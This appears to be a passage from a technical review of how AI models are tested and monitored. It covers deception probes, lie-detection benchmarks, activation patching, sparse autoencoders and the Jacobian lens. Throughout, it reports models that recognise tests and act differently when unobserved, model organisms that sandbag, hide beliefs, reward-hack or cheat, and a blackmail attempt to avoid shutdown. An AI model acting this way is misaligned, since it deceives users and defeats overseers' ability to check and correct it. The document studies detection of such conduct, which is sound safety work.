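Tests can provide useful evidence about a model without identifying it. Suppose the retailer starts with a 60% probability that its assistant is A, a 10% probability that it is B, and a 30% probability that it is C, which makes false claims to everyone. A long series of clean tests rules out C, raising the probability of A to 60/70, or about 86%, and that of B to about 14%. The odds of A against B are still six to one, so more tests of the same kind could not raise the probability of A any further.

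The limit disappears if B's recognition is imperfect. Suppose the testers add invented purchase histories to their accounts, and B recognises nine in ten of them as fake. Each failed refund then has a 10% chance of exposing B. B's chance of getting through 50 independent trials unexposed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The trials would not be independent if the invented histories all shared a flaw that B could recognise.

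Santos-Grueiro gives a formula that relates a model's possible change in behaviour to the strength of the cues:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and in use. I is how much information the model's surroundings give it about whether it is being tested or used, measured in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If I is zero, the model cannot behave differently in tests. To guarantee that a misbehaviour rate differs by at most one percentage point, I must be no more than 0.00005. A model that can pick the real example from a pair 95% of the time is probably getting far more information than that. But the formula gives only an upper limit on V, so such a model might still behave the same way in tests and in use.

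### Whether trust needs internal evidence

Santos-Grueiro concludes that restoring verifiability would require information beyond a model's inputs and outputs. Shen (2022) had taken nearly the opposite view in *Trust in AI*, arguing that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability, the ability to understand the model's inner workings, is neither.

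Shen treats trustworthiness as the probability that a model will fulfil a stated contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients learn to rely on their pacemakers. Interpretability may not be enough because an explanation of a model can be wrong. Anthropic's suppression experiment gives Shen some support here, since the researchers had to run the altered model and watch its behaviour to find out what their directions meant.

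The claim that running the model is necessary seems too strong as a general rule. A programmer could read the code of a ten-line program and prove, without running it, that it never refunds more than £50. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so the objection matters little in practice for now.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of success. Santos-Grueiro asks whether tests can identify how a model would behave in every situation, while Shen needs only a good estimate of how it will behave under one contract. If the retailer can sample the complaints its assistant will receive, and the assistant cannot distinguish the samples from live complaints, B will fail some of the tests. The theorem does not rule this out, because the tests now cover the situations that matter.

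Shen and Santos-Grueiro disagree mainly about situations that nobody can sample in advance and that a model might recognise as staged, such as a rare chance to attack outside software unobserved. Shen would infer the model's behaviour from related tests. That inference is reasonable for a pacemaker, which works the same way whether or not a doctor is checking it. Santos-Grueiro has the better argument for these situations. Shen's framework treats an AI system as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, but such a system can still respond differently to staged and real inputs if it can detect a difference between them.

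Current internal evidence may not be able to fill the gap. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that linking internal features to robustly good behaviour remains an open problem. Activations recorded during tests also cover only the tested situations, so two models could have identical activations throughout and still differ in a part of the network that no test activated. A model's weights determine what it will do in every situation, but nobody can yet read that from them.

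## Reading deception from a model's internal activity

Detecting deception in a single reply may be easier than predicting a model's future behaviour from its weights. A probe could not have told the retailer's assistants A and B apart during testing, when both honestly reported failed refunds. But the retailer could run the probe after deployment, where it might flag B's first false claim.

### How a linear probe works

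Most deception probes are linear, including all eight of the published ones that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, a token's activations form a long list of numbers, h. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to build a probe from them:

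1. Collect honest and deceptive replies. A shortcut is to tell the model to "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or a deceptive person, and then write the same factual statement into its reply both times.
2. Record h for each token at a chosen layer. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the recording stops at "The blue whale is the…", before the statement becomes true or false. The probe then has to learn from the effect of the instruction instead of the fact.
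3. Fit a list of weights w and an offset b, so that the score s = w·h + b is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Score a new reply by averaging s over its tokens.
5. Set a threshold using harmless text that played no part in the fitting. For a 1% false positive rate, choose the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed.

The expression w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. To find w and b, researchers usually minimise the logistic loss, which *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives as:

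loss = (1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−ys))

Here N is the number of training examples, and y is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. A score of 3 adds 0.05 to the sum if the example is deceptive, but 3.05 if it is honest.

### A strong early result

For *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity, using simple factual statements. They tested it on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading from a manager or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets like these. With a threshold intended to flag 1% of harmless replies, the probe caught at least 96% of the deceptive ones.

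Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the study's published code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the harmless replies, instead of first averaging the scores within each reply, as the study described. With the corrected threshold, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%, but the AUROC did not change. Since the corrected threshold caught fewer lies, it must have been higher, so the original had probably flagged more than 1% of harmless replies.

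The probe also raised false alarms on some honest replies. Natarajan and colleagues found that the same kind of probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction. In one test, they had a model play a Boeing spokesperson and told it to protect the company's reputation. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe still flagged the answer. The probe may have been reacting to a situation that called for a lie.

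### How many alarms are real

As in the earlier example of rare false claims, most alarms would be false even for a probe with the originally reported accuracy. The share of alarms that are real is:

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of replies that are lies, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. With one lie per 1,000 replies, 95% detection and a 1% false positive rate, this gives 0.00095/(0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%.

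Whether that is good enough depends on how much work it takes to check the alarms. If one in 1,000 of the retailer's 40,000 monthly statements were a lie, the probe would catch 38 of the 40 lies and wrongly flag about 400 honest statements. An employee could check every flagged statement against the refund log. At the same rates, a service that produced a billion replies a month would have about 11 million alarms to check.

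Catching every lie would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The choice of harmless text in step 5 is therefore very important, because a probe that flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions may flag many more of an assistant's replies to angry customers.

### Lies unlike those in training

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B wrote them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) explains that the benchmark sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by the subject of the belief that the lie contradicts. In some cases the model lies because it was instructed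 to. In others it hides insider trading or falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions did little better than chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. On the denials of hazardous knowledge, the Llama probe's AUROC was 0.12, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The strongest detector overall was a black-box one, which used only the model's inputs and outputs. Another language model read each transcript and judged whether it contained a lie. This judge could not detect the denials of knowledge either, because a transcript doesn't show whether a model that says "I do not know the answer" does know it. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected those lies.

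Natarajan and colleagues tested a standard probe for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets, including parts of MASK and Liars' Bench. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.984 on one set of instructed lies to 0.374 on MASK's well-known facts. It scored only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was in the activations but the standard probe had learned the wrong pattern. The study did not compare probes with black-box detectors.

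The paper proposes building a separate probe for each kind of deception. The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. They therefore wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, which inflates the figure. In a fairer test, on artificial data where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. The retailer could try this by contrasting instructions to admit that a refund failed with instructions to hide it. The resulting probe might still miss a kind of deception that nobody had thought of.

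A high overall score can also hide a failure to detect the lies that matter most. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B, but those figures combined instructed and spontaneous lies. At the threshold used, it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger one's. The paper does not consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle, but a developer who wants to catch spontaneous lies needs to catch subtle ones.

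An entire model trained as a lie detector also generalizes poorly to kinds of lie it wasn't trained on. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied in a given transcript. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt.

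### The labelling problem

All of these scores depend on somebody having labelled the lies correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack reliable labels for strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Such a label depends on the model's beliefs and intentions, which researchers cannot observe directly.

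Misleading behaviour may not be intentional. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only have learned to react to the name. Researchers can look for intention by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. For example, a dog might whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden once it is let out. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit rather than trying to deceive.

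Role-play makes intention even harder to judge. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the documents were secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label this a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked Gemini to guess the job of whoever wrote such a prompt, it often answered AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. However, the question may have made Gemini more suspicious.

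A prompt can also change a model's beliefs, which MASK assumes stay the same under pressure. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. But in MASK's scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They think Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, which would make the claim an error instead of a lie.

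Labels can be wrong for simpler reasons too. Hopkins and colleagues used GPT-5 to check their candidate lies, and about 25% of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check a part of Liars' Bench where a lie means choosing the wrong answer to a hazardous question. The model's answer differed from the official one in 34% of the cases labelled as lies. If many of those official answers are wrong, even a perfect lie detector would score badly on those cases.

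### Ways around the problem

One way to avoid judging intention is to look for any statement the model believes to be false. Liars' Bench uses this broader definition, as do Cooney and colleagues. It makes examples easier to collect, but the labels still depend on what the model believes.

Another way to label responses as honest or deceptive is to read the model's chain of thought. If the model writes that it will hide an error from the user, the label "deceptive" is fairly reliable. But researchers who relied on this method alone would label deceptive responses as honest whenever the model did not write down its plan to deceive. They could not then tell whether a detector had learned to recognise deception or only written plans to deceive.

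Actions may be better evidence. Suppose the retailer's assistant receives an error message, schedules a second refund attempt for the next morning and tells the customer the money has already been sent. The second attempt suggests that it knew the first had failed. Smith and colleagues see promise in studying agents for this reason, but warn that behaviour in realistic settings often has several possible explanations.

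Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might still work on strategic ones, but point out that nobody can test this without reliable examples of strategic lies. A researcher who replied to their paper, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, on the forum LessWrong had found work on lie detection "fraught and slow going" for the same reasons, but remained optimistic.

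### Model organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at AISI tried to obtain better labels by checking that their model organisms held the beliefs they denied. They first examined seven openly available families of model organisms and found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. Many were built from Llama-3.3-70B, whose self-reports are unreliable. Even before any special training, it falsely reported hidden goals or similar behaviour on 4 of 22 questions.

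The team then made 13 new model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with seven hidden behaviours between them. Four of the behaviours came from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted flaws. Some of the other models deliberately made mistakes on maths questions in English. The rest had learned that the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing it.

The researchers checked for the belief mainly by keeping only replies where the model's written reasoning showed it. They also gave some of the models new tasks that would reveal the belief indirectly. For example, translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French requires a choice between masculine and feminine forms. On 60% of such tasks, the Qwen 3.5 models assumed the gender they had learned, and the Qwen 3.6 models did so on 78%. On 94% of new problems, the maths models wrote about underperforming.

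The researchers compared four detectors on these models and on lies that 31 openly available models told when prompted. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | The reply and the chain of thought | 0.95 | 0.82 |
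| Probe on the reply, as in the 2025 study | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations when the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The performance of the probe on the reply fell partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC on the trained lies was still 0.75, so it often ranked lies above honest replies. But the probe was almost useless at the threshold the researchers had set using ordinary text.

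The "Did you lie?" probe seems to have failed for a different reason. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the researchers used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide the user's gender, so training the behaviour into the model seems to have made the lie harder to detect. Training a model to evade a detector could make detection harder still, but the researchers did not try this.

The judge leads partly because the team kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought. Any belief check has a similar bias, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. These tests therefore leave out lies that no available method can expose.

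One encouraging result is that all four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). The researchers did not test whether this holds for trained lies. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but may be useful as one tool among several in an audit.

### Detecting lies or detecting words

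Al Zami and colleagues tested whether probes respond to lying or to the wording of a lie. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between the average activations for the two as a direction, which requires no labelled lies. Across five Liars' Bench datasets, the direction's average AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.899, compared with 0.778 for a standard probe at the same layer. It also worked well for Gemma, but for Qwen it scored 0.441, below chance.

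Wording explains part of the success of activation-based lie detection on Llama. In the dataset on hazardous knowledge, 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge, while most of the honest replies were not. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. A detector using one activation direction, based on characters who pretend not to know things, caught 88% of the lies at a threshold that flagged only 1% of ordinary replies, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials.

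The researchers then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, the three main directions based on characters scored about 0.72 for Llama, no better than the best random directions. The researchers also built a new direction by contrasting questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, above the range for random directions. It scored narrowly above that range on Qwen but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. This suggests that activations can show whether a model knows an answer. But the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, so the direction may have partly tracked the topic.

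None of the six detectors tested at strict thresholds would be reliable enough to use alone. With thresholds set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest replies, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, a detector that caught 47% of lies would be right in about 4% of its alarms.

The team also applied its method to data from a public lie-detection contest, Aletheia's Quest. Its main detector would have come 16th of 30, while a standard probe would have come 5th. The leading entries used more active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* cautions that many of the contest's lies were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. Judges may do worse on lies they cannot check this way, especially when the judge is weaker than the suspect model.

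### What access is worth to an auditor

Outside auditors often cannot see a model's activations, because developers want to protect trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what such access adds to lie detection. They trained small neural networks as lie detectors for the four Liars' Bench models, using lies the models told when instructed to. They varied each detector's size, how much of the model it could use and how many transcripts it learned from.

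The biggest gain came from giving the detector activations from one layer, the one closest to the output. This raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts did not fully make up for missing activations. With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.92 for 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it was 0.98. Making the detector 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

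These benefits mostly applied to the kind of lie in the training data. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on others. For detectors that used activations, training on more transcripts lowered the average score on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028. For one kind, more access also lowered the score. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information lets a detector fit its training examples too closely. An auditor might therefore gain more from a few examples of a different kind of lie than from thousands of the same kind, although Hopkins and colleagues found no benefit from variety when they fine-tuned whole models.

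The 0.13 gain probably overstates how much access to a model's internal activity would help an auditor who has a good language model. The text-only detector used compressed word counts, so it could not follow an argument or notice a contradiction. The study did not include a capable language model as a judge, although that kind of detector had been the strongest overall on Liars' Bench.

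## Explaining a model's mechanisms and testing the explanations

In Natarajan and colleagues' tests, probes trained on a dataset's own lies could separate them from honest replies almost perfectly. This shows that the activations contained information about lying, but not that the model used it, because a network computes many things that have no effect on a particular answer. A probe might find a customer's first language in the activations of the retailer's assistant, even though the assistant would have given any customer the same answer about the refund. If the developers trained that signal away, they would change the marker without changing the assistant's behaviour, much as the heart drugs suppressed irregular beats without saving lives.

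Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and found an internal signal for the word "Spanish" whatever they asked the model to do with the passage. When they replaced that signal with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The results were similar across eight passages. The model must have used some information about the language to write Spanish, so the unchanged continuation shows only that it did not need this particular signal.

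### A worked example of activation patching

Researchers test whether a model uses a component by replacing, removing or amplifying it and measuring how the output changes. Replacing activations with those from another run is called activation patching. Suppose the retailer's assistant reads a message from the refund software and completes the sentence "Your refund has…". The testers run it on two prompts that differ only in whether the message says "failed" or "succeeded". They score each run by the log-odds of the two completions:

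score = ln[P("failed") / P("succeeded")]

They then repeat the "succeeded" run, but at layer 20 replace the activations at one word with those from the "failed" run. The numbers are invented.

| Run | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Message says "failed" | 4.0 | 55 to 1 for "failed" |
| Message says "succeeded" | −2.0 | 7.4 to 1 for "succeeded" |
| "Succeeded" run, patched at the status word | 2.5 | 12 to 1 for "failed" |
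| "Succeeded" run, patched at the customer's name | −1.9 | 6.7 to 1 for "succeeded" |

The gap between the unpatched runs is 6 points. Patching the status word closes 4.5 of them, or 75%, while patching the name closes 0.1, or about 2%. So at layer 20, the activations at the status word contain most of the information that determines the answer.

The patch moves everything stored at that word, so the testers still don't know what the activations represent. They also have to be careful about where they patch. Overwriting all the activations in the final layer would close 100% of the gap, but only because the model has already worked out its answer by then.

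The results of removing a component are harder to interpret. The output may stay the same because another component compensated, or it may change because the removal created activations that never occur in normal use and caused the model to malfunction.

### How much of the behaviour an explanation recovers

Researchers often combine the components that seem to matter into a proposed mechanism, called a circuit. They then disable everything else and see how well the model still performs. The faithfulness of the explanation is the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers:

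faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_disabled) / (M_full − M_disabled)

M is any measure of performance, such as the number of correct answers. M_disabled is the performance with the circuit disabled as well.

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still fail on the cases that matter most. Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 refund messages, 950 of them routine and 50 about partial refunds. The full model gets all 1,000 right, and the disabled one gets 500 right by guessing. The circuit gets every routine message right and every partial refund wrong. Its faithfulness is (950 − 500)/(1,000 − 500), or 90%, even though the circuit doesn't explain how the model handles partial refunds.

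Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If the full model has a log-odds score of 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 8 and 0, the averages are equal and the faithfulness is 100%, even though the circuit gives the two answers equal probability on the second prompt.

A circuit that kept 95% of the model's components would probably get a high faithfulness score while explaining very little. A faithfulness score is therefore more informative when reported with the circuit's size and the score of a random circuit of the same size.

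### Sparse autoencoders

Patching can show where information is, but researchers also want to know what it is. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so they look for more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations, h, from a few active features out of a very large set:

f = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Bf + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

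Here f lists how active each feature is, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts A, a, B and c to minimise the loss. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Instead of penalising activity, some versions allow only a fixed number of active features.

The penalty on activity can make training favour a less accurate reconstruction. Suppose one reconstruction has a squared error of 4 and feature activities that add up to 30, and another has an error of 6 and activities that add up to 5. With λ = 0.1, the second has the lower loss, at 6.5 compared with 7 for the first.

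A sparse autoencoder measures which features are active on an input. It leaves the reconstruction error unexplained, and it does not show whether the model uses a feature. A feature's label is an interpretation that researchers, or another language model, write after looking at the texts that activate the feature most. A feature labelled "refund errors" might actually respond to any apology from a company.

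### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for some of the original model's more complicated calculations. They usually hold the attention pattern fixed, meaning how much the model draws on each earlier word. This makes the influence of one feature on another simple to calculate:

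influence = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

If a feature for error messages has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for apologies, it contributes 1.5 to the apology feature. The researchers then remove the weakest connections, which leaves a diagram of the main steps from the prompt to the answer.

The graph does not explain why the model attended to some words more than others, because the attention pattern was fixed. It also omits whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and it describes only one prompt. The replacement model may reach the same answer as the original model in a different way, so researchers have to check the graph by intervening on the original.

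### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A good explanation should help people predict what a model will do when its circumstances change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this idea to test several interpretability tools on behaviour that had not been planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

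1. Give a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real WildChat conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses.
3. Have it edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measure how each edit changes the rate of the behaviour.
4. Have a judge score from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the resulting explanation, and keep those that score at least 8.

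In 26 of 30 responses explaining a piece of code with the function randomNum(max, min), Gemma 3 27B wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The true range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names probably caused it.

The researchers then gave a second model, the predictor, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15.

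In the baseline condition, the predictor received only the transcript. In the others, it could also make up to five queries with a tool that reads the target model's activations. The three tools were a sparse autoencoder with labelled features; an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, much like the tool Anthropic used on Claude Opus 5. The table gives the AUROC for each predictor on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

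| Predictor | Transcript only | With sparse autoencoder | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools did not help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Similar tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but those games used models with planted flaws, which can leave unusual content in the activations.

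One reason for the failure is that the tools' outputs rarely linked causes to effects. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal relationship for only three of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. Its descriptions also misled the predictor in one case, where Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" although the user had not named a channel. Gemma had copied a default value from the instructions for an unrelated tool, and changing that value stopped the behaviour. But xQc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default value did not matter.

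The study did not allow the predictor to intervene, because editing the prompt would have revealed the answer. It therefore could not test activation patching, and it did not test attribution graphs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that causal questions may require access to a model's weights or circuits as well as its activations. They also chose behaviours whose causes a simple edit can reveal. Interpretability tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, such as in finding out whether a model behaved differently because it knew, without saying so, that it was being tested. There is little reason to trust a tool on these harder cases if it fails on the easier ones.

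The researchers also trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved considerably, even on a type of prompt absent from the training data. But such predictions don't necessarily require introspection. In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the same records, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

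### Words a model is ready to say

The tool that Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, used to find the signal for "Spanish" was not in that comparison. Their Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that describes how small changes in one set of quantities affect another. The researchers calculated how small changes in the activations at each layer affect the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

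J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the model's table for converting final activations into a score for each token. The function norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because J is an average over many contexts, the lens can pick out words the model is generally disposed to output, even if it never outputs them in the current conversation.

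The study compares these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain, a small store of information available to many different processes. It takes no position on whether language models have subjective experiences. The lens produced meaningful lists from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. About 25 words were typically active at once, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

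To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers swapped one word's signal with another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it with "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

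Swapping the animals worked only in earlier layers than swapping the numbers directly did, with a gap of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. It is also evidence against the possibility that the signal for "ant" changed the answer only because it already contained some of the signal for "6".

In another experiment, the researchers built a probe for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split the probe's direction into a part that matched the lens's words and a remainder. The matching part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented this swap from affecting the lens's words. A sparse autoencoder could therefore reconstruct most of an activation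 accurately and still miss the part that most affects the answer.

Across 16 different questions, such as the capital or main language of a country, the swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved words whose signals were weak to begin with, so the lens may be missing some of what the model uses. Anthropic invited outside researchers to assess the study, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of its findings on an openly available model.

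### The lens as a marker

In one of the study's tests, Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the signals for such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The runs used only six prompts, but the result supports Anthropic's earlier finding that recognising tests affects this model's behaviour.

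The researchers also tried the Jacobian lens on a model organism trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even for a question like "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens, a simpler baseline that applies W directly to the activations without J, found neither word. This is an advantage for the Jacobian lens, though the researchers knew which words to look for.

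Another model organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its lists but almost never in those of a clean model. But these words were already common after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The signal may therefore partly reflect the documents a model was trained on.

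If the retailer's testers saw "fake" in the list just before a refund message, they would have good reason to check the log, but the word would not prove deception. When Sonnet 4.5 plays a fictional character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appear, so a monitor that looked for such words would raise false alarms about harmless role-play. Even if the monitor raised no alarms on the clean model in 40 requests, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate would be about 7%.

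A list without worrying words is even weaker evidence. The passage the model continued in Spanish shows that some behaviour does not depend on these representations, and well-practised misbehaviour might not either. The lens can also miss ideas that have no single-token name, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for review, but do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring a model.

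### Grading the evidence

Researchers have proposed ways to grade explanations by the strength of the evidence for them. CHIVE's score from 1 to 10 applies to a single explanation and depends on how well the experiments isolate the claimed cause. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat even the highest-scoring explanations as ground truth. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade whole methods instead. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers, which they applied to four methods:

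- **iRF** (iterative random forests) finds combinations of features that matter in a set of decision trees.
- **CD-T** traces how words and internal components contribute to a language model's output.
- **SPEX** hides parts of the input to find words that affect the output jointly.
- **GCT** produces explanations of what activates a brain region, then tests them on people in a scanner.

| Tier | What it requires | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
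|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model predicts well, and the explanation is faithful and useful | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2 | Independent experts can check the explanations efficiently | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | Explanations are stable and mean the same to different readers | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4 | The method works across many datasets and tasks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
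| 5 | New experiments or actions confirm what the explanations predict | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

The requirements are sensible, particularly the advice in tier 2 to have experts review explanations blind, with some deliberately implausible ones mixed in. The grades are less convincing. Yu helped develop all four methods, and iRF inspired the framework, so iRF's high grades are not an independent test of the method or the framework. The paper sets no numerical boundary between "partial" and "robust". iRF's top grade in tier 5 is based partly on the fact that 80% of its 20 leading predictions about fruit flies matched experiments already in the literature, but the tier requires new evidence. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments did confirm four of iRF's five predictions.

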